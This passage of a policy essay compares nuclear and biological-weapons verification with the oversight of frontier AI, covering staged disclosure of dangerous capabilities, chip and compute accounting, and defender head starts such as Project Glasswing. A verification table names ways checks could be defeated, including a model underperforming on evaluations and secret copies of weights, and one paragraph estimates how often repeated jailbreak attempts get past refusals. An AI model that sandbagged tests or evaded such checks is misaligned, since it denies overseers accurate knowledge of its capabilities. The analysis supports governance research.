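Another objection was that the virus might escape from a laboratory, which redacting a paper does not prevent. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) summarises the wider dispute over such research. Some scientists think less dangerous substitutes could provide many of the benefits, while virologists reply that substitutes often do not behave like the real virus. This dispute is about whether to do the experiments at all, but the board considered the papers only after both groups had finished the work.

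Reviewing work only when it is ready to publish therefore comes too late for the most important decisions. By then the viruses existed, and the researchers had careers and funding at stake. Earlier in the process, reviewers could have considered whether to proceed, what precautions to take, and who would receive the methods. The United States has since moved towards reviewing experiments before they begin.

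AI developers face a harder version of this problem. The flu researchers were looking for airborne transmission, so a reviewer could have foreseen the difficulty. A company about to train a general-purpose model does not yet know which dangerous abilities the model will have. A review before training should therefore settle how the company will handle a dangerous result, including who will learn what, without trying to guess the result.

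### Four parts of an AI report

The advisory board mostly had to choose between a full paper and a redacted one. A company reporting a dangerous model can share different parts of the information with different people, depending on what each of them needs.

| Part of the report | Who needs it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| That a model has crossed a threshold | Governments, including foreign ones; operators of exposed systems; the public | Rivals learn that the ability is achievable |
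| The evidence | Government evaluators and auditors; for a software flaw, the people who maintain the software | Test records may contain working attacks |
| The method of eliciting the ability | Government testers; developers of comparable models | Others can use it on models they already have |
| The model itself | Evaluators and selected defenders, through the company's servers | Nobody can recall stolen weights |

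The fact that a model has crossed a threshold should usually be public. Ord's point about feasibility is a reason for caution, but it applies less to AI. Governments in 1940 did not know whether an atomic bomb was possible, whereas AI companies already spend enormous sums because they expect their models to keep improving. Competitors probably already expected most of what OpenAI announced about Astra in August 2026. The exception is an ability nobody else is looking for, especially in biology. In that case, a government office could warn other governments privately and delay the public notice, or publish only the general category of risk.

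The evidence for a capability claim needs more careful handling than the claim itself. The public can judge the claim reasonably well from the kind of test, the score and the test's known weaknesses. Details of an unfixed software flaw should go first to the people who can fix it, who by convention get about 90 days to do so before publication. An evaluator needs the full records, because a summary can hide a badly designed test.

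When companies disclose a dangerous capability, they are most likely to underrate the risk of sharing the elicitation method, which includes the prompts, software tools and extra training that bring out the ability. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which improvements to an open-source biological design tool make it meaningfully better at designing pathogens. Anyone can already download the tool, so the danger comes from the improvements. A company may think a method is safe to publish once it has blocked that method on its own model, but the method could work on an open-weight model a few months later. Other developers still need the method, because without it they may underestimate what their own models can do.

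The number of recipients matters as well, as the French physicists saw in 1939. Suppose that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a method and that the chances are independent. Then the chance of at least one leak is:

- with 10 recipients, 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%
- with 100 recipients, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A coordinator can therefore send a general warning to thousands of hospitals but should send the method to only a few testing teams. Almost nobody outside the company needs the model's weights, since evaluators and defenders can usually work through supervised access.

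Companies should also leave out the same parts of every public report, whether or not the model is dangerous. If a company normally describes its biology tests in detail but leaves them out for one model, readers can guess what it found, much as Soviet readers learned from the deleted sentence.

### Confidentiality and accountability

Keeping information from attackers also keeps it from critics. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, argues that secrecy damages both deliberation and trust. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, expected a long monopoly because the United States and Britain were buying up the world's high-grade uranium ore. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilárd believed the Soviet Union could get enough ore to build a bomb relatively quickly,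 but secrecy rules stifled their objections. President Truman accepted Groves's view, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

Secrecy confused the military too. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, counting reserves, when the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. The public knew so little that news of Soviet spies easily caused alarm, which reduced support for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe accept that secrecy can sometimes help cooperation, for example by letting leaders make an offer that a hostile public would punish, as in Nixon's approach to China.

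An AI regulator could end up in Groves's position if it alone saw the evidence. It might overstate a threat from foreign models to justify faster development at home, and anyone who disagreed would lack the facts to challenge it. A company could also exaggerate a danger to advertise its model, or play one down to protect a launch.

Companies and officials can be held accountable without publishing everything. Citizens mainly need to know that a model crossed a threshold, when the company found out, whom it told and what officials did next, none of which helps an attacker much. The error about uranium might have been discovered if a few well-informed critics had been free to challenge Groves in front of the president. For AI, a legislative committee and an outside evaluator could both see the confidential evidence and state publicly whether they agree with the regulator's conclusion. Each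 extra reader makes a leak more likely, but two or three add little risk.

Confidentiality should also have an end date. Breit told editors in 1940 that the withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates. A regulator could similarly publish reports after a year unless it gave reasons for an extension. This would suit most software flaws, which become much less useful to attackers once users have installed a fix. Instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades, so a regulator would have good reason to keep extending their secrecy.

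## Checking declarations and answering violations

A regulator, a legislative committee and an outside evaluator can all read the same confidential report without knowing whether it is true. Nuclear inspectors compare a state's declarations with their own measurements. If the figures disagree, other governments have to decide how to respond. The nuclear record includes failures both to detect violations and to act on them.

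### Counting plutonium

Inspectors start with bookkeeping. The operator of a nuclear plant adds what arrived to the opening stock, subtracts what left, and compares the result with a physical count. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 110 kg and counts 306 kg at the end. It should have 310 kg, so 4 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, but plutonium also sticks to pipes, and every scale has some error. If the plant's measurements are typically off by 3 kg in total, a gap of 4 kg is unremarkable. If they are typically off by half a kilogram, inspectors should investigate.

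This method gets weaker as plants get bigger. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant, which is meant to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 1% error on that amount is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a theft, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the missing amount must be about 3.3 times the standard error, or roughly 260 kg.

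Balancing the plutonium accounts every month helps, because a 1% measurement error on a month's plutonium is less than 7 kg. But the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect in a month would be about 22 kg, and a thief could take 2 kg at a time. If a scale always reads slightly low, the monthly errors also add up instead of cancelling out.

The IAEA therefore adds seals and cameras. Once inspectors have measured what is in a container, they seal it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, they don't need to measure the contents again. Cameras show whether anyone moved material between visits. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If it breaks, they have to measure everything again.

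All of this works only in places inspectors know about. In the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and found its declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site. The world learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

In response, the IAEA's member states agreed on the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, nuclear fuel research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles that reveal past enrichment. This makes it much harder to hide a whole programme, but the protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force. Iran applied it for some years without ratifying it and stopped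 in 2021.

### Which nuclear tools would work for AI

Supporters and critics of an "IAEA for AI" mostly argue about the agency as a whole. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, instead examined 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. She sorted them by the source of the information: the state itself, the agency's inspections, or anything else, such as news reports and tips from other governments. For each tool she looked for a counterpart that could check how a company develops its models or uses its computing power. She then considered four kinds of feasibility:

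- technical: how complex the tool would be to put into practice
- institutional: whether one actor could set it up alone or several countries would have to cooperate
- political: who would be willing and able to use it
- temporal: whether it would take about a year, or many years

Krawec gives a high rating to an AI version of the IAEA's database of public information. The agency's software searches the web for nuclear keywords, adds new items twice a day, and tags each one by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard the items. An AI database could collect model announcements, patents, research papers and chip shipping records, and independent researchers could build it without permission.

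Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can give the IAEA more information than the rules require, for example about their trade in uranium ore concentrate, and can report more often. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. They could add incident reports and more detailed test results, but any company could stop reporting when it had something to hide.

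The physical inventory listing, an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a facility, receives the low rating. The AI counterpart would be a confidential list of the chips, memory and networking equipment in a data centre. Krawec thinks the idea is sound but unlikely to happen in the short term, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement of how easily someone could introduce each tool, not how well it would catch a cheat. Rating the tools on how well they catch cheating might nearly reverse the order. A public database contains only leaks and what companies chose to publish, whereas the inventory listing supplies the figures for the plutonium calculation above. The easiest tools to copy are therefore the ones that the IAEA uses to supplement its inspections.

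They are still worth having. Krawec stresses that the agency's strength comes from comparing different sources, and public information can tell inspectors where to look. Iran's secret nuclear work came to light through Iranian whistleblowers, and the inspections followed, according to Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*

### Counting chips and computation

Outsiders can check chips more easily than any other part of AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* ranks checks based on computing power among the most promising. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a summary of the board's brief, adds that outsiders may soon be able to check where a company trains its models, where its training data came from, and whether it followed its safety procedures. Researchers understand the inner workings of models too poorly to verify what models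 can do by examining those workings.

| What a company might declare | How outsiders could check | What could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| The number of chips it owns | Manufacturers' sales records, serial numbers, site visits | Smuggled chips |
| The location of its large data centres | Satellite images, heat, electricity use | Splitting the work among many small sites |
| Its large training runs | Records of chip use, monitoring devices | Falsified records, or training disguised as other work |
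| The results of its evaluations | Outside testers repeat them | A model that underperforms, or a different model submitted for testing |
| That it has made no secret copies of a model's weights | No reliable method | |
| That no small training run has produced a dangerous ability | No reliable method | |

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can count them one by one. A 1% accounting error at a large plutonium plant leaves enough material unaccounted for to make ten bombs. By contrast, if a company with 100,000 chips could not account for 1% of them, the missing 1,000 chips would need about eight years to complete a training run at roughly California's compute threshold, which 32,000 chips could complete in 90 days.

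But a count of chips doesn't show what they are used for. A company can use the same data centre to answer customers' questions during the day and train a model at night, so inspectors would also have to account for computation. If they review 90 days of activity at this company, they have to account for 9 million chip-days. A secret training run at California's threshold would take up about 32% of them, which would be hard to hide. A run at the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower, would take up only about 3%, so inspectors who could account for activity only to within 5% would miss it.

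Material accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because less remains than the records show, but it cannot reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original file stays in place. Algorithmic advances are just as hard to track, because they may consist of a few lines of code or an idea in someone's head.

Baker nevertheless concludes from a study of nuclear arms control that, with preparation, checking compliance would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. The study covers AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. Random sampling shows why the conclusion is plausible. Suppose a country has a million chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden training run. An inspector who examines 100 chips at random has a 96% chance of picking at least one of the 32,000 (1 − 0.968¹⁰⁰).

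This works only if each chip keeps a trustworthy record of what it has done, and today's chips do not. Baker's optimism therefore depends on engineers developing secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing the owner's secrets. It also depends on states starting an inspection system before it is complete, so that they can expand it quickly if they later decide they need to.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and four co-authors, 2025) describes six layers of verification, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. Much of this technology has yet to be built or tested against determined attackers.

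Governments may also distrust the monitoring hardware. A Chinese official would want to know whether an American-designed chip that reports on its own use also sends data to American intelligence, and an American official would have the same worry about a Chinese-designed chip. CADE's summary mentions multilateral audits of the hardware, jointly run data centres, and cryptographic methods that confirm a claim without revealing the underlying data. Nuclear states have had a similar problem, since an inspector who examines a warhead too closely could learn how to build one. However, they did not have to let the inspector's equipment run inside the warhead.

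Some researchers want hardware that prevents violations as well as recording them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue for a global "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Their options include chips that enforce a ceiling on computation and chips that need a licence to run. To keep up with better algorithms, they would adjust the limit whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before.

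Each reduction would make the rules harder to check, because it would bring smaller data centres into the system and shrink a secret run's share of activity. Eventually the run would be too small to distinguish from measurement error, as it is at the EU's threshold in the example above.

### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

When governments negotiated the BWC around 1970, the Soviet Union opposed on-site inspections. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons, and many officials thought such weapons had little military value, so Western governments accepted a treaty without an inspectorate. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or an ally may have a veto. Russia used this procedure in 2022, when it accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. The council rejected Russia's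 request for an investigation, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then broke it by expanding its weapons work under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and the dispute continued for more than a decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

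Even with access, inspectors might have struggled to identify weapons work, because it can pass for peaceful research. Revill (2023) reports in *Verifying the BWC* that the world had 51 laboratories at the highest level of containment in 2023, about half of them smaller than a tennis court. Inspectors would rarely find proof, so governments would have to make a political judgement from many clues.

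Governments tried to fill the gap in the 1990s. Experts examined 21 possible measures, from monitoring scientific publications to interviewing staff on site, and concluded in 1993 that some of them could help if used together. Diplomats then began negotiating a binding protocol, under which an organisation of about 250 people would carry out about 100 visits and inspections a year for $30 million. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the inspections would put trade secrets at risk and would not catch a determined cheat.

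This argument has some force, because an inspection that finds no violations can create false confidence. But the Soviet programme depended on large factories and thousands of staff, and even occasional visits would have made it riskier to run. The protocol would also have been cheap. According to Revill, the IAEA budgeted $164 million for verification in 2022, whereas the BWC's meetings and four-person support unit cost about $2.1 million in 2023.

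Verification did not return to the formal agenda until 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of a draft report. On verification, the draft mainly proposes another working group. Delegates were still arguing about what that group should discuss and whether any arrangements could be legally binding, a point on which the United States raised questions. An earlier CBW Events report says the diplomats leading this part of the talks had found that members agree that some kind of verification is needed but hold very different views on the details.

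The Biological Weapons Convention Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes training governments that struggle to complete their annual declarations and encouraging them to submit partial ones in the meantime. This might raise the number of declarations, but nobody would check them.

The group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. Its final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference of all members in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that members remain divided over how far states may restrict exports of biological materials and technology. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode if members fail to agree.

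CBW Events points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared and gives the BWC much of the credit. It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed, because the difficulty of controlling these weapons in battle may also have discouraged states from acquiring them. Frontier AI has no comparable drawback to discourage its developers, because the models that pose the risks also earn them money.

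### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The first failure in Iraq was that inspectors didn't detect its nuclear programme until 1991. Enforcement was then unusually effective, because Iraq had just lost a war and the Security Council gave inspectors sweeping powers. They dismantled most of the programme during the 1990s. In March 2003 the IAEA told the council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, which shows that governments don't always accept accurate findings.

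In North Korea, inspectors detected the violation early. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, and had done so only once. IAEA scientists analysed samples from the plant and found that it had done so several times. The agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In 1993 the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council, which only called on it to cooperate, since China opposed sanctions. An agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994, but it broke down in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006, thirteen years after the board's report had warned other governments.

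For a time, enforcement against Iran seemed to work. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the council imposed sanctions. These helped bring about a deal in 2015, under which Iran limited its nuclear work and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal unravelled after the United States, rather than the inspected party, withdrew in 2018. Wasil reports that the Trump administration considered the terms too generous and the inspections too weak, while the deal's supporters denied this.

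The next crisis came on 12 June 2025, when the board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States soon joined in. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

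Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At that level it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the material remains at one site, but cannot verify this. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. In the most recent quarter they visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

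Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says the strikes have made safe access impossible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that the agency's director general sees no technical obstacle. In June 2026 Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that allowed up to 60 days to negotiate a final deal, as Global Issues' *US-Iran deal* reports, but inspectors did not regain access. In September Iran's president said his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

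On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and both can veto any action by the council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the move "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

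The bombing was also a form of enforcement. It destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, which probably slowed any attempt to make a bomb. But it also broke the IAEA's continuity of knowledge. Russia's ambassador to the agency argued that the United States had itself undermined cooperation, since inspectors had access until the bombing started (Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Draft Resolution at IAEA Demands Iran Open Up on Sites* (2026)). Russia has its own interests here, but it is right about the access. Other governments may now wonder whether declaring a sensitive site makes it safer or more likely to be attacked.

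### What would fail first for AI

For copied weights and small training runs, detection would fail before enforcement did. Better enforcement would make little difference, because nobody can punish a violation they don't know about.

For large training runs, responding to a violation is likely to be harder than detecting one. Outsiders could probably find a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, and methods for checking what the chips are used for are under development. But the leading developers are in the United States and China, and each country can veto a Security Council resolution against itself. The Security Council process is also too slow. North Korea first tested a bomb thirteen years after the IAEA reported it to the Council, whereas a large training run may take three months. By the time diplomats agreed on a response, the company would have a finished model that it could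 copy.

Governments can act much faster against companies in their own territory. The American order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models in 2026, for example, needed no international vote. Enforcement is harder when a government wants its developers to break the rules or breaks them itself.

Countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment can also stop supplying a violator without asking the Security Council. This could work well against a country that depends on imports. It would do less against a country with a large stock of chips, because those would keep running, and almost nothing against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. Chips that stop working unless their licences are regularly renewed would solve the problem of existing stocks, but few governments would give a rival the power to switch off their data centres.

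Politics also limits detection, even where the technology is good enough. At the end of 2026 no international body has the right to enter an AI data centre, and the auditors under the American accord report to the companies' own boards. Outsiders therefore depend on satellite images, public information, whistleblowers and whatever developers choose to share. Governments could give inspectors access long before they agree on penalties. Access would be useful even without penalties, because a government that can see its rival is not racing ahead has less reason to race itself.

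The Iran deal of 2015 offers one way around the veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A veto could therefore block continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions came back, although Russia and China disputed its legality. An AI agreement could work similarly, so that chip deliveries would stop automatically after a confirmed violation and resume only if the members voted for it. But the returning sanctions did not get inspectors back into Iran's bombed sites, so an AI agreement would also need to give violators a reason to let inspectors return.

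## Giving defenders a head start: software vulnerabilities

Inspections and penalties take years to negotiate, but a company that has built a dangerous model can start helping defenders within days. In cybersecurity, defensive deployment mainly means giving the people who write and run software early access to the model, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers find them.

Several other practices resemble giving defenders a head start. In a staged release, a company gradually widens access to catch problems while the model has few users, and those early users may be anyone. Trusted-user access gives vetted people a model with fewer restrictions than the public version, and it can continue long after general release. A pause keeps the model from everyone, including defenders, so on its own it only postpones the problem.

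OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is an example of trusted-user access. Individuals verify their identity online and businesses apply through a company representative, according to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* (2026). The highest tiers get a model that refuses less security work and can analyse a program without its source code. In August 2026 OpenAI combined this approach with a delay. It held back its Astra model and days later gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of an existing model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber was useful to defenders, but it was an older model than Astra, the one they had to prepare for.

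### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Defensive deployment extends a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which is how the software industry usually handles a newly found flaw:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the people who maintain the software.
2. The maintainers confirm it and write a patch.
3. They release the patch, and users install it.
4. The finder publishes the details.

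By convention, the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it. If a patch comes out sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after the patch so that users have time to install it, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains. Keeping the flaw secret until then protects users, and the deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring the report.

A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Users who are slow to install the patch may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

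O'Brien and colleagues extended this practice from single flaws to dangerous abilities. The extension is difficult because a single flaw usually has an owner who can repair it, while a model that is good at finding flaws can produce thousands of reports at once for hundreds of owners.

### The adaptation buffer

A dangerous ability soon becomes cheap to reproduce, so Toner wants governments to use the adaptation buffer, the time before the ability is widely available, to prepare rather than try to stop its spread indefinitely. She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can keep new models private for a while, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities sooner, so that preparation starts earlier. Much of the preparation need not involve AI, and could include training the operators of power and water systems or planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

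For any particular flaw, a head start is long enough if:

time until attackers have equal tools > time to find + time to check + time to fix + time to install

Suppose that finding a flaw takes one day, checking it two weeks, writing the patch two weeks and installing it 60 days. The total is 89 days, which fits within a four-month buffer. If the people who check reports have a two-month backlog, the total rises to about 150 days and no longer fits. A model that finds flaws twice as fast would save only half a day, so once finding is quick, nearly all the time that can still be saved is in checking, patching and installing.

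The buffer can also end suddenly. Toner warns that a new technique might make models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case defenders would get no warning.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer. When it began on 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave eleven outside partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

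The partners were to use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The model's listed price was $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards before joining. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

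The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical) in the first month. Anthropic reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Both companies have engineers who can repair their own code.

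Open-source software is harder to repair because it often depends on volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published these figures on 22 May:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The model suspected a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| People assessed the finding | 1,752 |
| They confirmed a real flaw | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| They confirmed a real and serious flaw | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
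| Anthropic reported a serious flaw to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patched it | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the assessments. Their results suggest that most of the flaws the model reported were real but that it often overrated their severity. The 530 reports include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

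### How long is the queue?

If 62.4% of the 6,202 suspected flaws were real and serious, the model had found about 3,870 of them. Suppose, generously, that all the reporting and patching took place in the 45 days between the launch and 22 May. Then:

- Anthropic reported 530 ÷ 45 ≈ 12 flaws a day, so reporting the other 3,340 would take about 280 days
- maintainers patched 75 ÷ 45 ≈ 1.7 flaws a day, so patching the other 3,795 would take more than six years

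The second figure is too pessimistic because it is calculated as if the queue had been running steadily, when it has only just begun. If Anthropic sent out 12 reports a day and every maintainer took exactly 39 days to write a patch, then by day 45 Anthropic would have sent 540 reports, but maintainers would have patched only the 72 that arrived in the first six days. These numbers are close to the real ones, 75 patched out of 530, even though no patch in the example takes longer than 39 days.

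The early figures probably exaggerated the problem in other ways too. Maintainers of different projects work in parallel, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but the true average may be longer because such an early figure leaves out unfinished repairs.

If the low share of patches in May was mainly a matter of timing, it should have risen a lot by the autumn. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, which covers flaws of every severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in September the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and 2,096 as reported but not fixed. By 2 November it listed 217 as fixed and 4,866 as reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's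 *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

According to the November figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. But thousands of those reports were recent, so this figure has the same bias as the one from May. A fairer comparison is between the 217 fixes and the 2,298 flaws that maintainers already knew about in September. That gives about 9%, even though maintainers had had around two months or more to act. The ledger may well miss many repairs, since Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patches in September, about twice as many. But even 421 patches would be less than a fifth of the flaws known by then, so timing doesn't explain most of the gap.

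Checking the findings has turned out to be a large part of the problem. Of the 7,349 findings in the November ledger, 28% were duplicates or had been withdrawn. Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used cURL software, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Of those 34, nineteen were not security flaws and six were real but minor.

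Delays in checking also waste work, because someone else may fix a flaw before the report arrives. This happened with 18 findings in the September ledger. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that by June, ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication.

In October Anthropic acknowledged that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the findings themselves. Garrity objects that this moves the burden of review onto the volunteers the project had promised to help. The objection seems right for a software project with one overworked volunteer, but a well-staffed one may prefer to get all the findings at once.

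Attackers will probably never exploit most of the flaws in the queue. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of recorded flaws had risen sharply in the first half of the year, while the number that attackers exploited had not grown. This is somewhat reassuring, although few attackers had a tool like Mythos during that period. It also suggests that defenders should judge a programme by how quickly the most dangerous flaws are repaired, which Anthropic's totals do not show.

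### How long the head start lasted

Mythos Preview had a rival the same month, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in the AI Security Institute's tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The developer of a rival model can also restrict access and watch for misuse, so its release does not automatically give attackers the same ability.

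General release shortens the head start further, and how much depends on the model's safeguards. OpenAI held Astra back in early August because it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities. A model gets this rating if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also gets the rating if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems, given only a general goal. Versions of Astra with protections against misuse were public by 1 December, so the delay lasted less than four months.

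Those protections have improved. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the previous model. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.915²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can ban a user who keeps trying. Still, model safeguards of this quality probably do more to slow attackers than to stop them.

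An open-weight model ends the head start more completely, since nobody can monitor its users or ban them. The best measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares them on the same tests. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

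If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict this, because Mythos was an unusually large advance. A four-month gap is also shorter than the 135 days the disclosure convention allows, which gives maintainers up to 90 days to write a patch and users another 45 to install it.

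Meanwhile the frontier kept moving, as AISI's simulated company and industrial networks show:

| Test network | Date in 2026 | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a 32-step attack along a planted route | April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | By late May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | By late May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
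| Zero Energy: a hardened network with no planted route | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April result comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. The May results come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and the December count comes from Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical successful run cost $168.

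Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration error let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The testers had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. These faults make it hard to say exactly how much better Astra is than Mythos, but they do not explain why the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network, or why the Astra models developed attack techniques of a kind AISI had not seen in earlier tests.

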